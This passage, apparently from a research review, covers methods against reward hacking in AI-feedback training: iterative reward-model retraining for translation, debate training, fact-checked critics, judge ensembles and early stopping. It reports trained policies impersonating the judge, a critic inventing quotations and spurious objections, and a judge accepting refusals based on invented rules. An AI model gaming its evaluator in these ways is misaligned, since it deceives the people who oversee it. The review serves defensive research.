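RIVAL alternates between two steps. First, the current translator translates a set of source texts, and the reward model trains with the ranking loss described earlier to score the stronger translations above these new ones. The training data also keeps some outputs from previous rounds. Then the reward model stays fixed while the translator trains against it with GRPO. If the translator has learned to invent content, the next round includes examples of this among the translations the reward model learns to score lower.

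Retraining alone was unstable. On the subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 3.13 for the untrained model to 3.26 in the first round and 3.68 in the second, then fell to 3.53 in the third, while the COMETKiwi score kept rising. GPT-4o had also written the stronger translations, so its ratings may partly measure how closely the translator imitates GPT-4o.

To stabilise training, Li, Yu and colleagues gave the reward model a second output that predicts a translation's BLEU score against the stronger translation. The reward model learns this from pairs with known scores, then predicts BLEU without a reference. They tested the addition on WMT news translation.

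| Training | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Ranking only, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Ranking only, round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 27.65 | 71.19 |
| Ranking only, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| Ranking and predicted BLEU, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
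| Ranking and predicted BLEU, round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 32.90 | 72.37 |
| Ranking and predicted BLEU, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

With ranking alone as the reward, BLEU fell in every round after the first while COMETKiwi rose. Adding predicted BLEU to the reward made both rise, and COMETKiwi ended slightly higher than with ranking alone. The fall in BLEU was therefore not needed to raise COMETKiwi, and it had been largely unnecessary for MT-R1-Zero too. Because BLEU was now part of the reward, COMETKiwi was the only measure of the news translations outside the reward. Li, Yu and colleagues report no judge scores or human ratings for this experiment.

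Training also worsened translation for languages it did not cover. From English to German, the version with predicted BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 on BLEU and from 71.53 to 68.74 on COMETKiwi. Supervised training lowered the scores further, to 22.16 and 67.88.

Retraining targets errors that appear when the policy moves away from the reward model's data. It can't correct a fault in the stronger translations, and it may teach the reward model to penalise any wording that GPT-4o would not choose. It also takes a lot of compute, since the reward model in this study had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the translator.

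### Adding an opponent

A judge may miss an error that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. In debate training, a second player criticises the output before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The problems have known answers, so the researchers could measure true accuracy without using it in training.

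The first player, Alice, writes a solution. The second, Bob, sees the solution and writes a critique. A judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, is trained to play both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not updated during training.

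In the comparison without Bob, the judge's reward rose while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with peaks of 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers without a reliable way to measure quality can't choose the best checkpoint, so they benefit from a method whose results don't collapse when training runs too long.

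They also tracked how well the judge separated correct solutions from wrong ones. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide when most solutions are correct, so they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}$$

*a* and *b* are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of those along with 24 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 75% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.08. The judge's MCC fell steadily without Bob and remained stable for much longer when Bob was included.

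Some obvious alternatives did worse. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions directly than when it scored them one at a time. GRRM, by contrast, succeeded in ranking translations together, but it was trained specifically to compare them. Using critics that were not trained alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than using no critic.

### The critic can exploit the judge too

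Bob's reward depends on persuading the judge, whether or not his criticism is true. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Accuracy then collapsed, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

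Even with the limit, Bob mixed genuine objections with complaints about ambiguous wording in the problem. One version of Bob's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but Bob stopped doing so during training because agreeing with Alice earned no reward.

Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

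Another experiment suggests a limit to how much a critic can teach the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob, the critic, on known answers with fixed solutions from Alice, he quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. He improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy.

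Debate does not always reduce exploitation. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which the policy became more accurate while the critic increasingly deceived the judge with spurious objections. They think their own harder problems and more capable models may explain why their results differed.

### Would debate work for translations and summaries?

No experiment has yet settled this for text without a checkable answer. Kenton and colleagues call it the most critical open question and warn that a judge may find it much harder to separate sound arguments from merely plausible ones when no objective answer exists.

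Debate might settle some translation errors, such as missing clauses, wrong numbers and reversed meanings, more easily than it settled mathematics problems. If a critic quotes a source clause that the translation omits, the judge can confirm the omission by reading two sentences. The mathematics judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so finding a flaw in the reasoning was not enough, and it sometimes had to work out the answer itself.

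Style would be much harder. If Bob earns more whenever the judge lowers Alice's score, he has a reason to criticize every unusual but valid wording, and Alice could respond by translating more literally to give him less to criticize. Quality also varies by degree, so a judge who hears about one clumsy phrase in each of two translations may mark both down equally, even if one has five other faults. For long texts, 150 words would not be enough to describe every serious error.

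Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training on such tasks with a small policy and judge, and measuring the result with a stronger held-out judge. This is the gold-judge design described earlier, and it could fail as it did when gpt-oss-120b accepted refusals based on invented rules. Translation would be a better test because professional annotators can mark individual errors. An experiment could compare training with and without a critic, and have annotators count omissions and mistranslations separately from stylistic faults.

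### Critics whose claims face an outside check

A false accusation from Bob can earn as much reward as a true one. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove that incentive by rewarding the critic only when an external check confirms the error. They trained models to write short biographies. The critic names one fact that is probably wrong, and a program compares it with Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic scores 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed.

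A single check can stand in for many because a text with no errors has to pass whichever check the critic chooses. If *R*(*x*, *y*, *c*) is 1 when output *y* meets criterion *c* and 0 when it does not, then

$$\prod_c R(x,y,c)=\min_c R(x,y,c)$$

The product and the minimum of the criterion values are each 1 only if the text meets every criterion. A perfect critic would always find the criterion with the lowest value, but real critics miss some errors, so the writer can still get a full reward for a flawed text.

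The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. FactTune-FS checks every fact, while ArmoRM is a fixed reward model that does not check facts. FactScore is the share of facts that are correct.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
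| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC produced the fewest factual errors and needed about a sixth as many checks as FactTune-FS. But FactScore both provided the checks in training and measured the results, so any mistakes it makes could have inflated both methods' scores. The test set covered only 50 people.

An ablation with the smaller Qwen3-4B model shows why the critic has to keep learning. Judging by FactScore alone would favor a fixed critic over a trained one, 0.825 to 0.817, but the writer got the higher score by saying less. With the fixed critic, it gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the trained critic.

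Replacing the checks with random verdicts left the writer slightly worse than before training, at 0.607, so the method depends on a reliable validator. Biographies can be checked against Wikipedia and programs can be run against tests, but nothing comparable exists for the tone of a translation. Outside checks on translations might work best for numbers, names and omissions.

### Combining several judges

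If judges make different mistakes, a policy should find it harder to exploit all of them at once. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper on combining reward models, compares three ways to turn several scores *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>k</sub> into one:

$$\bar r,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\text{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

Scores from several judges can be combined by taking their mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, λ times the variance, from the mean. Suppose three judges all give a faithful translation 4 points. Two of them miss an omission in another translation and give it 5, while the third detects the omission and gives 3. The faulty translation has the higher mean, 4.33 to 4. The faithful one scores higher under the lowest-score rule, 4 to 3, and under the penalised mean with λ = 1, 4 to 3.44. If all three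 judges miss the omission, the faulty translation scores higher under every rule.

The simple model of judge error shows how quickly shared mistakes limit the benefit. The average error of *k* judges has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With σ = 1, using four judges instead of one would raise the gain from 71% to 89% of a perfect judge's if their errors were independent, but only to 74% if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

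The results of *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) fit the pessimistic case. It trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. Four models evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they assigned to "Yes". One was the generator itself, and the other three were fixed models from different developers. The ensemble's reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

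That experiment used the mean score, which the 2023 paper describes as not conservative because one model that overrates an output can still raise its reward. Using the lowest score instead might have delayed the decline, but one overly strict judge would then have determined the reward for every unusual output.

Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) raises this problem and looks for a way to estimate uncertainty with one reward model. Another drawback is that using every available judge in the reward leaves none for the evaluation.

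### Stopping before quality falls

Early stopping is meant to end training before the reward fails, on the assumption that it eventually will. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping after *k* consecutive falls in an evaluation score and keeping the checkpoint with the highest score.

Suppose the scores are 70, 74, 76, 75, 77, 76, 74 and 73. With *k* = 1, training stops at the fourth checkpoint and returns the third, which scored 76. With *k* = 3, it continues to the eighth and returns the fifth, which scored 77. A larger *k* wastes more computation but makes the decision to stop less sensitive to noise. If quality has stopped changing and the scores vary at random, the probability of one fall is 1/2, and the probability of three in a row is 1/24.

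Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation that mixed healthy runs with runs in which the model exploited its reward. Simpler rules, based on a fixed amount of training or on the training loss, either stopped 65% of the healthy runs or failed to stop more than half of the runs with exploitation. The simulation can't show whether a real evaluation score will fall when quality does.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) supports choosing a checkpoint by its reward on prompts that were not used in training, but the same judge scores both sets. The paper acknowledges that it has no comparison with other judges or with people. Relying on the same judge is risky. In Kenton and colleagues' results without a critic, the judge's reward also rose on new problems while accuracy on them fell, because tricks such as impersonating the judge work on any problem. Detecting such tricks requires a different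 evaluator, although new prompts can expose memorised answers.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a method that stops training when a statistical detector finds signs of reward hacking. With Llama 2 7B, this gave better results than a standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty. The researchers used GPT-4 both to judge which answers were better and to identify reward hacking, so the result needs confirmation from another evaluator.

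Early stopping can't improve the reward, so at best it selects the best checkpoint from the existing run. In the mathematics experiment, stopping at the ideal point would have given the model without a critic an accuracy of 72.6%, two points below debate. Early stopping also ends training on every kind of input at once. A translation model may still be improving on legal texts when it starts to drop clauses from subtitles, and a single average score would not show this difference.
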